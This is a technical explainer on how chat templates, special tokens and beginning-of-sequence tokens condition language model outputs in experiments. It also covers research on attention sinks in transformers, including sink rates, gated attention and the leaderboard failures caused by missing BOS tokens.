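# How special tokens, role markers and tokenizers change language model behavior in experiments

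## What the model receives when an experimenter sends a prompt

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Researchers study its behavior by sending it prompts and measuring how many benchmark questions it answers correctly, which requests it refuses, or whether it corrects its own mistakes. Before a prompt reaches the network, software cuts the text into units called tokens, replaces each one with a number, and adds tokens that mark where the input starts, who is speaking and where the reply should begin. For some models, the software also adds lines of text, such as a date or the model's name. The network processes these additions in the same way as the prompt, so they are part of the experimental conditions, even though published descriptions usually give only the prompt.

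### Tokens, token IDs and special tokens

A token is a unit of text from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. It can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Its token ID is its number in that list, and the network receives only this number. The network's first layer holds a matrix with one row of learned values per vocabulary entry. This layer looks up the row for each ID, and the rest of the network computes with those values.

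A program called the tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens. Many current models use byte pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from single bytes. An algorithm finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in a large sample of text, merges that pair into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. Since any text is a string of bytes, the tokenizer can encode any input. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". It estimates that one token covers three to four characters of English, or 1.5 to 1.8 characters of Chinese.

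The question "What is the capital of France?" becomes seven tokens in Meta's Llama 3.1, one for each word and one for the question mark, with each space attached to the word that follows it. The IDs are 3923, 374, 279, 6864, 315, 9822 and 30. They are specific to Llama's vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has about 152,000, and many of the same words have different IDs in it.

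Developers reserve a few vocabulary entries, called special tokens, to mark structure. Ordinary text does not produce them. PyTorch's tutorial *Fine-Tuning Llama3 with Chat Data* demonstrates this with Llama 2, whose beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token has the ID 1. If a user types the characters that spell this token, the tutorial's tokenizer returns three ordinary tokens (529, 29879 and 29958), and the network receives no start signal. The tags that Llama 2 puts around a user's instruction are also ordinary text, which the tokenizer breaks into pieces. Llama 3 replaced these tags with special tokens. Its BOS token has the ID 128000, and its end-of-turn token has the ID 128009.

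Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 entries. Byte pair encoding produced 151,643 of them, and the other three are special tokens that end a document, open a turn and close a turn. None of the three is a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and developers differ on whether a model's input should start with one.

Developers train models to change their behavior when certain special tokens are present. Such a token, or a fixed field built from such tokens, is a control token. For example, Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists one that turns on the model's written reasoning when it appears in the system instruction. Vendors often use "control token" for every special token, including those that only mark a boundary.

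### Why every earlier token affects the output

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the first stage of training for Meta's models, which converts a large body of text to tokens and trains the network to predict the next token. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. To produce a reply, software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end.

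Write c for the complete input sequence and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of a reply y. The probability of the whole reply is then

p(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The sequence c appears in every factor. Software can give a text model a date or the speaker's name only as tokens in c, next to the question. Any one token may have very little influence, and training may have reduced that influence almost to zero, but the formula still includes the token. Small influences can also grow. If an extra token in c changes the first word of a reply from "The" to "Paris", the model generates every later word from a different beginning.

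### From a message to a rendered prompt

An experimenter who works with a chat model writes a list of messages, each with a role and some content, instead of writing c. For the question about France, the list has one entry, with the role "user" and the seven-token question as its content.

A chat template turns this list into a single sequence, called the rendered prompt. The template is a short program that the developer distributes with the tokenizer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used open-source model library, describes the steps. The template goes through the messages in order and puts role markers around each one to label the text as the system's, the user's, the assistant's or a tool's. It also adds any default text the developer wrote into it. The tokenizer then converts the result to token IDs.

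At the end of the sequence, the template can add a generation prompt, the tokens that open the assistant's turn. A chat model only continues a sequence, so if the sequence stops after the user's question, the model may extend the question instead of answering it, as Hugging Face warns in its guide. Adding a marker for the assistant makes an answer the plausible continuation. The guide mentions Llama as a family that has no tokens before the assistant's reply. That is true of Llama 2, where the reply directly follows the tag that closes the user's instruction, but Llama 3 and later versions have a generation prompt.

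### One question in three models

Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 each use a template that formats the same list, with its single user message, differently. All three are open-weight models from 2024, so anyone can read their templates. The numbers in parentheses below count the tokens each part contributes, including line breaks.

| Part of the rendered prompt | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 2 |
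|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the sequence | BOS token (1) | nothing (0) | BOS token (1) |
| System block | header with the role "system", a knowledge cutoff, a date, end-of-turn token (25) | turn opener, "system", default text naming the model and its maker, turn closer (21) | none (0) |
| Frame around the question | header with the role "user", end-of-turn token (5) | turn opener, "user", turn closer (5) | turn opener, "user", turn closer (5) |
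| Generation prompt | header with the role "assistant" (4) | turn opener, "assistant" (3) | turn opener, "model" (3) |
| Tokens the experimenter did not write | 35 | 29 | 9 |
| The question itself | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Whole rendered prompt | 42 | 36 | 16 |

The Llama version follows the format in Meta's *Llama 3.1*. Each header consists of a special token, the role name and a second special token, followed by a blank line. The template adds two lines to the system block, even when the application developer supplies no system message. One gives the model's knowledge cutoff as December 2023, and the other gives the current date, which is 23 July 2024 in Meta's example. These two lines take up 20 of the 35 added tokens. Meta's example also contains "You are a helpful assistant", which comes from the developer's system message.

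The Llama prompt begins with the token IDs 128000, 128006, 9125, 128007, 271. These are the BOS token, the token that opens a header, the word "system", the token that closes the header, and a blank line. The question's seven IDs are in positions 31 to 37. The sequence ends with 128006, 78191, 128007, 271, which are the assistant's header and another blank line.

Qwen2.5 adds no date. Its template inserts a default, "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant.", only if the experimenter supplies no system message. These 16 tokens about the model's identity then come before any prompt, even an unrelated question about geography. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), such defaults are meant to help a model answer questions like "Who are you?"

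Gemma 2 adds the least to the prompt. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, its instruction-tuned models use only two roles, "user" and "model", and developers should put any system-level instruction inside the first user message. The template distributed with Gemma 2 raises an error if it is given a system message. A study that gives "the same system prompt" to all three models therefore has to put it under a different role marker for Gemma. Google's written example also omits the BOS token that the template file puts before the first turn marker, so a prompt copied by hand from the example may lack that token.

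For a question this short, the experimenter has written 17 percent of the Llama prompt, 19 percent of the Qwen prompt and 44 percent of the Gemma prompt. The template adds the same number of tokens however long the question is, so its share becomes small when the question is several hundred tokens long. The template always supplies the first and last tokens of the sequence. In all three models, the last token contains a line break that the experimenter didn't type, and the network predicts the first word of its answer from that position.

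These formats change between versions. Qwen3 dropped the default sentence, and Gemma 4 has new turn markers and a system role. Llama 4's header tokens are spelled differently from Llama 3.1's, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Experimenters would need to measure whether a date or a default sentence changes their results.

### Base models and post-trained models

A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, in which it learns to continue text. An experimenter normally sends it the prompt text itself, after a BOS token if the model expects one. The model may give an answer if that is a likely continuation, but little keeps it on the subject afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from the largest Llama 3.1 base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with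 George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations and the calendar for 2009.

A post-trained model has had further training to answer as an assistant. Lambert divides this training into instruction tuning on example conversations, tuning on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. All of it uses the chat template. In instruction tuning the developer renders each example conversation and trains the network to predict the assistant's reply, leaving the prompt tokens out of the training loss. Let x stand for the messages, T for the template and k for the tokenizer, so that k(T(x)) is the rendered prompt. For one example with the reply y, the quantity that training reduces is

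−[log p(y₁ | k(T(x))) + log p(y₂ | k(T(x)), y₁) + … ].

Across the training set, x and y vary enormously, but the template T stays the same. The system message, the number of turns and the tool descriptions may all differ between examples, but T formats them the same way each time. The loss above therefore directly constrains the model's replies only under T, its native template. Behavior under another template, or under none, depends on how far the learned behavior carries over.

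The choice of wrapper is also arbitrary. Google tells developers fine-tuning a base Gemma model that they can use any markers, as long as they use the same ones in training and afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B started from the same base model but use different role markers. Experimenters therefore can't infer a post-trained model's format from its family or base model. The base model itself may not have learned the markers. PyTorch notes that Llama 3's base model has the additional special tokens in its vocabulary but has not been trained on them.

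Researchers can work directly with the effect of post-training on these tokens. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) further trained chat models on plain text in other languages, which has no role labels. They expected this to damage the models' ability to hold a conversation. As one remedy, they copied the original learned values for each special token back into the new model. They hypothesized that a token such as the one that opens a turn helps activate instruction-following.

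### What the experiment measures and what the paper reports

A behavioral experiment here means one that scores a model's output. A benchmark compares the answer with a key, or compares the probabilities the model gives to several fixed options. A refusal test sends requests and records how often the model refuses. A self-correction test asks the model to check an answer it has already given, so the message list contains the first question, the model's answer and a request to review it. The template renders the whole list again, with the earlier answer under the assistant's role marker. Studies of the network's internal activity are a different kind of work, but they start from the same rendered prompt.

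All of these experiments draw on one distribution,

p(y | k(T(x))).

Papers usually describe the measured quantity as p(y | x), the probability of the reply given the message. This shorthand is fine as long as the template T and the tokenizer k are fixed and the reader knows what they are. But suppose two groups test the same weights with the same questions, and one applies the native template while the other sends the bare text. The first group measures p(y | k(T(x))) and the second measures p(y | k(x)). Both may report p(y | x), which would not explain a difference between their scores.

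Hidden conditioning comes from the difference between the two expressions. It consists of tokens that are in the rendered prompt, and so affect the output, but are missing from the description of the experiment. The date in a Llama prompt is hidden conditioning if a paper prints only the question, but not if the paper also identifies the exact template and the date used, because a reader can then rebuild the sequence.

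An experiment on models A and B compares p_A(y | k_A(T_A(x))) with p_B(y | k_B(T_B(x))), where only x is the same on both sides. A difference in refusal rates between Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 could therefore come from their weights or from one model receiving a system block when the other did not. Giving both models the same wrapper would not show which, because at least one of them would then be working outside its post-training format. Users arguably care about the comparison between complete systems, each with its native template, but that comparison is not enough to support a claim about what the weights alone have learned.

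The experimenter may not have chosen T deliberately. Many groups run benchmarks through an evaluation harness, software that builds prompts, queries the model and scores its answers. lm-evaluation-harness' *chat templates*, the documentation of one such program, describes the chat template and the system instruction as separate command-line options, both independent of the layout of the question and its answer choices. Readers therefore cannot tell from the benchmark's name and questions whether the run used a template.

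Experimenters may be unable to find out exactly what a commercial model receives. *Chat Templates*, an article in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, compares the messages a developer sends with the rendered prompt for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models. The template adds a knowledge cutoff, the current date, a reasoning setting and a statement of the model's identity. It also relabels the developer's "system" message as a "developer" message and reserves the system role for its own configuration text. OpenAI published that format, but the article reports that Anthropic and other leading developers had not disclosed theirs. For those models, a paper can give x and the request settings, but only the company that runs the model knows k(T(x)).

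## Why models direct so much attention to the first token

The first token of a rendered prompt, usually a BOS token or a turn opener, carries almost no meaning, but large parts of the network direct most of their attention to it. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning is called an attention sink. Research on how sinks form helps explain why removing the BOS token disrupts some models and barely affects others.

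### Attention weights must sum to one

Current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, called a hidden state, for each token and update it through a stack of layers. Attention is the only step in which one token's hidden state takes in information from other tokens. Each layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel.

A head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token j up to and including i. A rule called the causal mask excludes later tokens. Each comparison gives a score,

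s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d,

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii)].

The head's output is the weighted sum A_i1 v_1 + … + A_ii v_i. The layer applies one more linear step to this output and adds the result to token i's hidden state.

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when the pattern it responds to is absent. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token, which has the shortest value vector in the sequence, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

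A small example shows the effect. Suppose a head is updating the third token of a sequence. The first token has the value vector (0.02, −0.01), and the other two have (1, 2) and (2, −1). With weights of 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the output is

0.9 × (0.02, −0.01) + 0.06 × (1, 2) + 0.04 × (2, −1) = (0.158, 0.071).

This vector has a length of 0.17, while the two later value vectors each have a length of 2.24, so the head adds almost nothing. If we remove the first token and keep the other two weights in the same proportion, they become 0.6 and 0.4, and the output becomes (1.4, 0.8), with a length of 1.61. The head then adds about nine times as much, although nothing in the text warrants the larger output.

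If the fixed sum causes sinks, models without it should not develop them. Gu, Pang and colleagues tested this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) by training models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings. With softmax, 18 percent of heads had a sink on the first token. The researchers then replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token between zero and one independently of the others. The share fell to 0.4 percent, and the model predicted text slightly better. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the share rose to 30 percent. At one billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid cut the share from 45 to 2.5 percent and raised the prediction loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

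*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on one synthetic task built around a trigger token, any softmax model with low error must attend strongly to the first token from every position other than the trigger. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, solves the same task with almost no attention on the first token.

### How many heads have a sink

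The usual measure is the sink rate, which Gu and colleagues introduced. For head h in layer l, take the weight that each of the T tokens gives to the first token, and average these weights to get a_lh. In a model with L layers and H heads per layer,

sink rate = (number of heads with a_lh > ε) / (L × H).

The threshold ε sets how much attention a token must receive to count as a sink. Gu and colleagues chose 0.3 because it was fairly strict and gave results that did not depend much on the length of the text, but they note that there is no principled way to find the best value.

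Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold of 0.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. They measured the first 64 tokens of 170 texts, including scientific prose, emails and chat logs.

| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink rate at ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

In the largest model, 78 percent of heads give the BOS token more than four fifths of their attention on average. This sink rate is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as a share of attention. It also depends heavily on the threshold. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found a sink rate of 94 percent for Llama 3.1 8B at a threshold of 0.3, on different texts. Sink rates from two papers are comparable only if the threshold and text length match.

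Sinks develop during pretraining, and post-training changes them little. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99.0 percent for the base version of Llama 3 8B and 98.9 percent for the chat version. The difference was larger for Mistral 7B, at 97 percent for the base model and 88 percent for the chat model. An experimenter who sends plain text to a base model therefore has to consider the first token just as much as one who uses a chat template.

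### How the first token attracts attention

In the early layers, a few entries of the first token's hidden state grow to hundreds or thousands of times their normal size. Researchers call these massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the middle layers carry them forward, and blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In Llama 3 8B, the growth happens in the second layer. In every model the researchers tested, more than 98 percent of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed in the first position.

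Before each attention step, the network rescales each token's hidden state to a standard size. If a few entries in the first token's hidden state are enormous, the rescaling shrinks all the others to nearly zero. The resulting vector is almost the same whichever token comes first, so the attention heads can compute nearly the same key for it in every prompt.

One might expect such a key to be large. Gu and colleagues found the reverse in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. The short value vector explains why attending to this token adds little. The short key should lower its attention score, but the score also depends on the angle θ between query and key:

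q · k = |q| × |k| × cos θ.

The queries of later tokens point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key, which makes cos θ large. For example, suppose the vectors have 128 entries and the query has length 20. A first key of length 3 with a cosine of 0.8 has a score of 4.2, while a later key of length 15 with a cosine of 0.05 has a score of 1.3. After softmax, the first token gets about 18 times as much weight as the later one, although its key is only a fifth as long.

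Gu and colleagues concluded that the first token works like a bias, a fixed quantity that the network can use in any prompt. They tested this by giving each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero. The attention sinks moved to the extra key, the sink rate on the first token fell from 18 percent to zero, and prediction loss stayed the same.

Massive activations help produce this fixed key in existing models, but sinks can form without them. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with seven billion parameters and changed one design choice at a time. An extra rescaling step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate only fell from 46 to 45 percent. Another form of rescaling cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink rate rose to 61 percent.

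### The over-mixing account

Attention weights have a fixed sum, so unused attention has to go somewhere. Barbero and colleagues propose a reason why having so much unused attention helps a model. Each attention step averages information from several tokens, and over many layers this can make the hidden states of different tokens so similar that the network loses the distinctions between them. The researchers call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down.

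Their argument rests on a bound on how far a change in one token can spread. Let h_i(0) be the input vector of token i and h_j(L) the hidden state of a later token j after L layers. Then

‖∂h_j(L) / ∂h_i(0)‖ ≤ C^L × Σ (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_L).

The left side measures how strongly token j responds to a small change in token i. C limits how much any one layer can amplify a change. The sum covers every path from i to j, where in each layer a path either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. The factor w for a step is the attention the receiving token gives the sending token, summed over all H heads, plus 1/H if the path stays at the same token.

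In a model with one attention head per layer, a change to one token can affect a later token through a path that moves to a new token in each of three layers. If each attention weight on the path is 0.3, the path contributes 0.3³ = 0.027. If the first token acts as a sink that takes 90 percent of the attention in each layer, and the other weights shrink in proportion, each weight on the path falls to 0.03 and the path contributes 0.000027, a thousandth as much. The first token attends only to itself, so it can't pick up the change and pass it on.

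This is an upper limit, and the actual effect may be far smaller. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token would normally change them too. Barbero and colleagues therefore tested the effect in Gemma 7B. They took a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language", which keeps the number of tokens the same. They compared the hidden states for the two versions in every layer, once with the BOS token and once without it. Without the BOS token, the one-word change altered the hidden states of the other tokens much more, and attention was spread over more tokens.

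The result fits the theory, but it comes from one word in one paragraph. Removing the BOS token may also put Gemma in conditions it wasn't trained on, so some of the extra sensitivity could come from general disruption. Either way, studies of how models respond to rewording can overestimate a model's normal sensitivity if they leave out the BOS token.

The theory also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. The models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces had many. The prediction that larger models have more sinks has weaker support. It holds in the three Llama 3.1 models, but Gu and colleagues found the trend in only one of the five model families they compared, Pythia.

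Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long texts. In later experiments, Sun and colleagues suppressed sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, which counts against this claim. They propose instead that sinks steer some heads toward nearby words. Limiting the spread of information may well be useful, but a model can evidently do so without a sink.

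Changing the information the first token carries can also change a model's answers. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) altered the causal mask in a single layer so that the first token could attend to the whole prompt. This weakened the sink and moved attention toward the prompt's content. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 77.3 to 78.6 percent with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, and from 72.7 to 73.9 percent with Gemma 3 12B. These gains are about the size of the reported standard deviations, so the evidence is modest.

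### The BOS token or the first position

In Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the BOS token normally comes first, so an ordinary prompt can't show whether the token or its position causes the sink. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by swapping the BOS token with the 16th token of each text. They also ran texts with no BOS token. The table gives their sink rates at a threshold of 0.3, for 100 texts of 64 tokens.

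| Model | First position, BOS in place | First position, BOS moved to 16th | 16th position, BOS moved there | First position, no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

In the two Llama models, an ordinary word in the first position becomes an attention sink, and so does a BOS token in the middle of the text. In Mistral, the sink mostly stays on the BOS token, wherever it appears. Qwen2 7B and Pythia 1B, which don't add a BOS token, had sink rates of 82 and 73 percent on whatever token came first.

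Peng and colleagues found the same split. Removing the BOS token cut the sink rate from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral, but only from 94 to 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. The drop in Llama came from the first two layers. From the third layer onward, the rate was 95 percent with or without the token. Llama needs two layers to turn an ordinary first token into a sink, while the BOS token can act as one from the start.

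It is unclear why Mistral differs. Peng and colleagues suggest the cause is sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Later tokens cannot attend directly to the first one, so a sink based on position would be less likely to develop. They did not train matching models to test this explanation, and it is weakened by Gu and colleagues' finding that small models with sliding windows still formed a sink on the first token of the text, even without a BOS token. Whether a model relies on the BOS token also depends on how its developer used that token in pretraining.

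The network's position information had little effect on the sink rate. Most current models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, a method called RoPE. Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In Llama 3.2 3B without a BOS token, the sink rate went from 92 to 91 percent. They then forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the causal mask already forces the first token to do. Its sink rate rose from 0.1 to 74 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and from 0 to 51 percent in Qwen2 7B, but only from 4 to 15 percent in Mistral.

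Peng and colleagues explain how attending only to itself can mark a token. The first token's attention output is a single value vector, while every later output is an average. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. In their simplified model, all value vectors have length one and make the same angle with a common direction, and the cosine of that angle is α. If the attention weights are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected squared length of the output is

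α² + (1 − α²) × (p₁² + p₂² + …).

The first token has a single attention weight of one, so its squared length is one. With α = 0.5 and ten equal weights, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. Measurements in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B show the same pattern, with an average attention output length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at the 65th. Later steps detect this difference and amplify it into the massive activations.

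### What happens when the first token repeats

This mechanism fails when a text consists of one repeated token. The average of identical value vectors is the same vector, so every token's attention output looks like a first token's. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate on the first token fell to zero for such texts in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They proved that in models with rotary position encoding, all the repeated tokens have identical hidden states. All of the tokens develop massive activations, and the attention spreads across them. GPT-2 XL adds a separate learned vector for each position, which makes the copies distinguishable, and its sink rate stayed at 62 percent.

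Kiya and colleagues inserted one different token into texts that repeated a single token. In Llama 3.2 3B, the repeated tokens before the insertion kept their massive activations, and those after it lost them. We would expect this if the network identifies the first token by its unmixed output, because every position after the insertion averages two different values. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently. In Mistral and Pythia, the result depended on which tokens the researchers used.

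Ordinary prompts rarely repeat one word throughout, but software can easily add a second BOS token. Peng and colleagues measured how repeating a token at the start of a text affects a model's loss on the rest, where higher loss means worse predictions. In one condition they repeated the BOS token, and in the other they left it out and repeated the first ordinary token.

| Model | One BOS token | Two BOS tokens | Eight BOS tokens | No BOS, first token once | No BOS, first token eight times |
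|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.66 | 2.68 | 2.93 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.22 | 3.27 | 3.92 | 3.32 | 3.66 |

A second BOS token harmed Llama 3.1 8B's predictions less than leaving the BOS token out, but eight copies harmed them more. Mistral's predictions improved slightly without a BOS token, with loss falling from 2.44 to 2.39, even though its sink almost disappeared. A collapse in the sink rate therefore doesn't show that a model performs worse. These tests used texts of at most 64 tokens and measured only next-token prediction, so they don't show how these changes would affect longer prompts, refusals or benchmark answers.

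### Architectures that depend less on the first token

Some recent models give each head another way to add nothing. One method is gated attention, which multiplies the head's output by a number between zero and one:

gated output = output × σ(x · w).

Here x is the current token's hidden state, w is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention goes. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without gates. Their main version had a separate gate for each entry of the output. Gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7 to 4.8 percent averaged over layers, and from 83 to 4 percent in layer 21. The gated models also predicted text better.

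Other groups have reproduced the effect. In Peng and colleagues' models with about one billion parameters, gates reduced the sink rate from 54 to 0.5 percent at one training setting and from 68 to 0.8 percent at another. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a drop in first-token attention from 8.4 to 1.3 percent in the smaller Pythia 410M. However, Sun and colleagues found that gates removed sinks only when they depended on the current hidden state. Sinks remained strong when the gates were fixed or depended only on the token's identity or position.

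OpenAI took another approach with its gpt-oss models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of the softmax, which lets it attend to no token at all. Calling this number b, the weights become

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / [exp(b) + exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_ii)].

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one. If exp(b) is nine times the sum of the other terms, 90 percent of the attention goes to no token, much as it went to the first token in the example above. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this design.

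The learned number is mathematically a kind of gate, as *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves. Write Z for the sum of the exponentials over real tokens. The new weights equal the ordinary softmax weights multiplied by

Z / (Z + exp(b)) = σ(log Z − b).

When no token has a high score, Z is small and the head adds little. This gate depends only on the attention scores, whereas Qiu and colleagues' gate has its own learned weights.

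In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Queipo de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that gpt-oss-20b still has sinks on its BOS token, especially in the middle layers. They hypothesize that the sinks remain because the BOS token's value vector, though short, can add a small, constant amount to each head's output. The learned number in gpt-oss cannot replace this contribution because it has no value vector. They did not test the hypothesis by training a model.

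Experimenters may have no attention-sink measurements for the newest large models. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that its developers published benchmark scores but no sink measurements. When Rizwan and colleagues tested gates in models with only about one million parameters, they did not see the large reduction in sinks that Qiu and colleagues had found. Results from models that small are weak evidence about Kimi K3, so an experimenter would have to run it with and without its usual first token to find out how much that token matters.

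## Missing, added and duplicated beginning-of-sequence tokens

Leaving out the BOS token can ruin one model's predictions but barely change another's. Much of the difference comes from how the developer arranged documents during pretraining, as Barbero and colleagues showed by training small models that differed only in that arrangement.

### How pretraining decides whether a model needs the token

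For pretraining, developers usually join documents end to end and cut the text into fixed-length pieces. A special token marks each boundary between documents. Some developers also put a BOS token at the start of every piece, wherever the cut falls. Barbero and colleagues compared these methods in Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters. They trained each model on 30 billion tokens in 2,048-token pieces, then measured its loss on 100 held-out texts with and without a BOS token in front.

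The table shows each loss as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 15 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens at each step.

| Position of the token in training | Each token could attend to | Test input | Sink rate | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at document boundaries | the whole piece | with token | 65% | 2.69 | 14.7 |
| Only at document boundaries | the whole piece | without | 65% | 2.70 | 14.9 |
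| Always first in the piece | the whole piece | with token | 91% | 2.69 | 14.7 |
| Always first in the piece | the whole piece | without | 0.05% | 7.56 | 1,920 |
| Before each document | its own document | with token | 83% | 2.67 | 14.4 |
| Before each document | its own document | without | 50% | 2.68 | 14.6 |
| Always first in the piece | its own document and the BOS token | with token | 91% | 2.67 | 14.4 |
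| Always first in the piece | its own document and the BOS token | without | 0% | 7.78 | 2,390 |

In two models trained with the BOS token always first, removing it made the correct next token less likely on average, by a factor of about 130 in one and about 166 in the other. Removing it had little effect on the models trained with the token only as a document marker.

The training recipe explains why only some models are damaged when the starting token is missing. If every training piece starts with the same token, the network can build its attention sink from that token's embedding and never has to learn to build one from anything else. Without the token, no sink forms, and the later layers receive hidden states unlike any in training. If the token only marks boundaries, most pieces begin partway through a document, so almost any word can come first. The network then has to learn to build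 a sink from whatever comes first, and it can do the same at test time. The models with a BOS token before each document were probably undamaged for the same reason, since a document that runs past a cut continues in the next piece without a BOS token.

As with Mistral 7B, sink strength doesn't predict the loss. Another of the small models, trained with only end-of-document tokens and attention limited to each document, had a sink rate of 28 percent, but its loss of 2.67 was as low as that of the models with a 91 percent sink rate. Experimenters have to measure predictions or answers to find out whether a missing token matters, because attention maps can't show this.

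Text length may matter too. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B addition prompts of increasing length and compared its final hidden states with and without the BOS token. The states differed more on longer prompts. The researchers did not score the sums, so the result doesn't show how many more answers were wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on a check that uses only short prompts.

### Released models that ran without it

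Developers seldom publish how they placed the BOS token in pretraining, so users tend to discover that a model depends on it when they get bad results. *Evaling llm-jp-eval (evals are hard)* (Lin, 2024) describes a case close to the pretraining experiment. The Japanese-English model shisa-7b-v1 failed almost completely on the Nejumi leaderboard, which ranks models on Japanese tasks. A related model tuned on essentially the same data, shisa-gamma-7b-v1, was at the top of the open models tuned for Japanese. shisa-7b-v1 had always been trained with a BOS token, but the leaderboard's prompts left it out. When Lin added the token to the start of the default prompt, the model scored almost as well as shisa-gamma-7b-v1.

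Google's Gemma 2 had a similar problem in 2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models. In the forum thread *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the user saishf noticed that the nine-billion-parameter chat model ranked below Microsoft's Phi-3-medium on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, although the test's creators had Gemma slightly ahead. Another user pointed to a math score of zero. The leaderboard's staff found that the base model's scores were low as well, and said the cause was "most likely" one line in their copy of lm-evaluation-harness. The line ensured that Gemma models received a BOS token, but it didn't yet cover Gemma 2. The main version of the harness had included the fix for two weeks. The staff patched their copy and ran the evaluations again.

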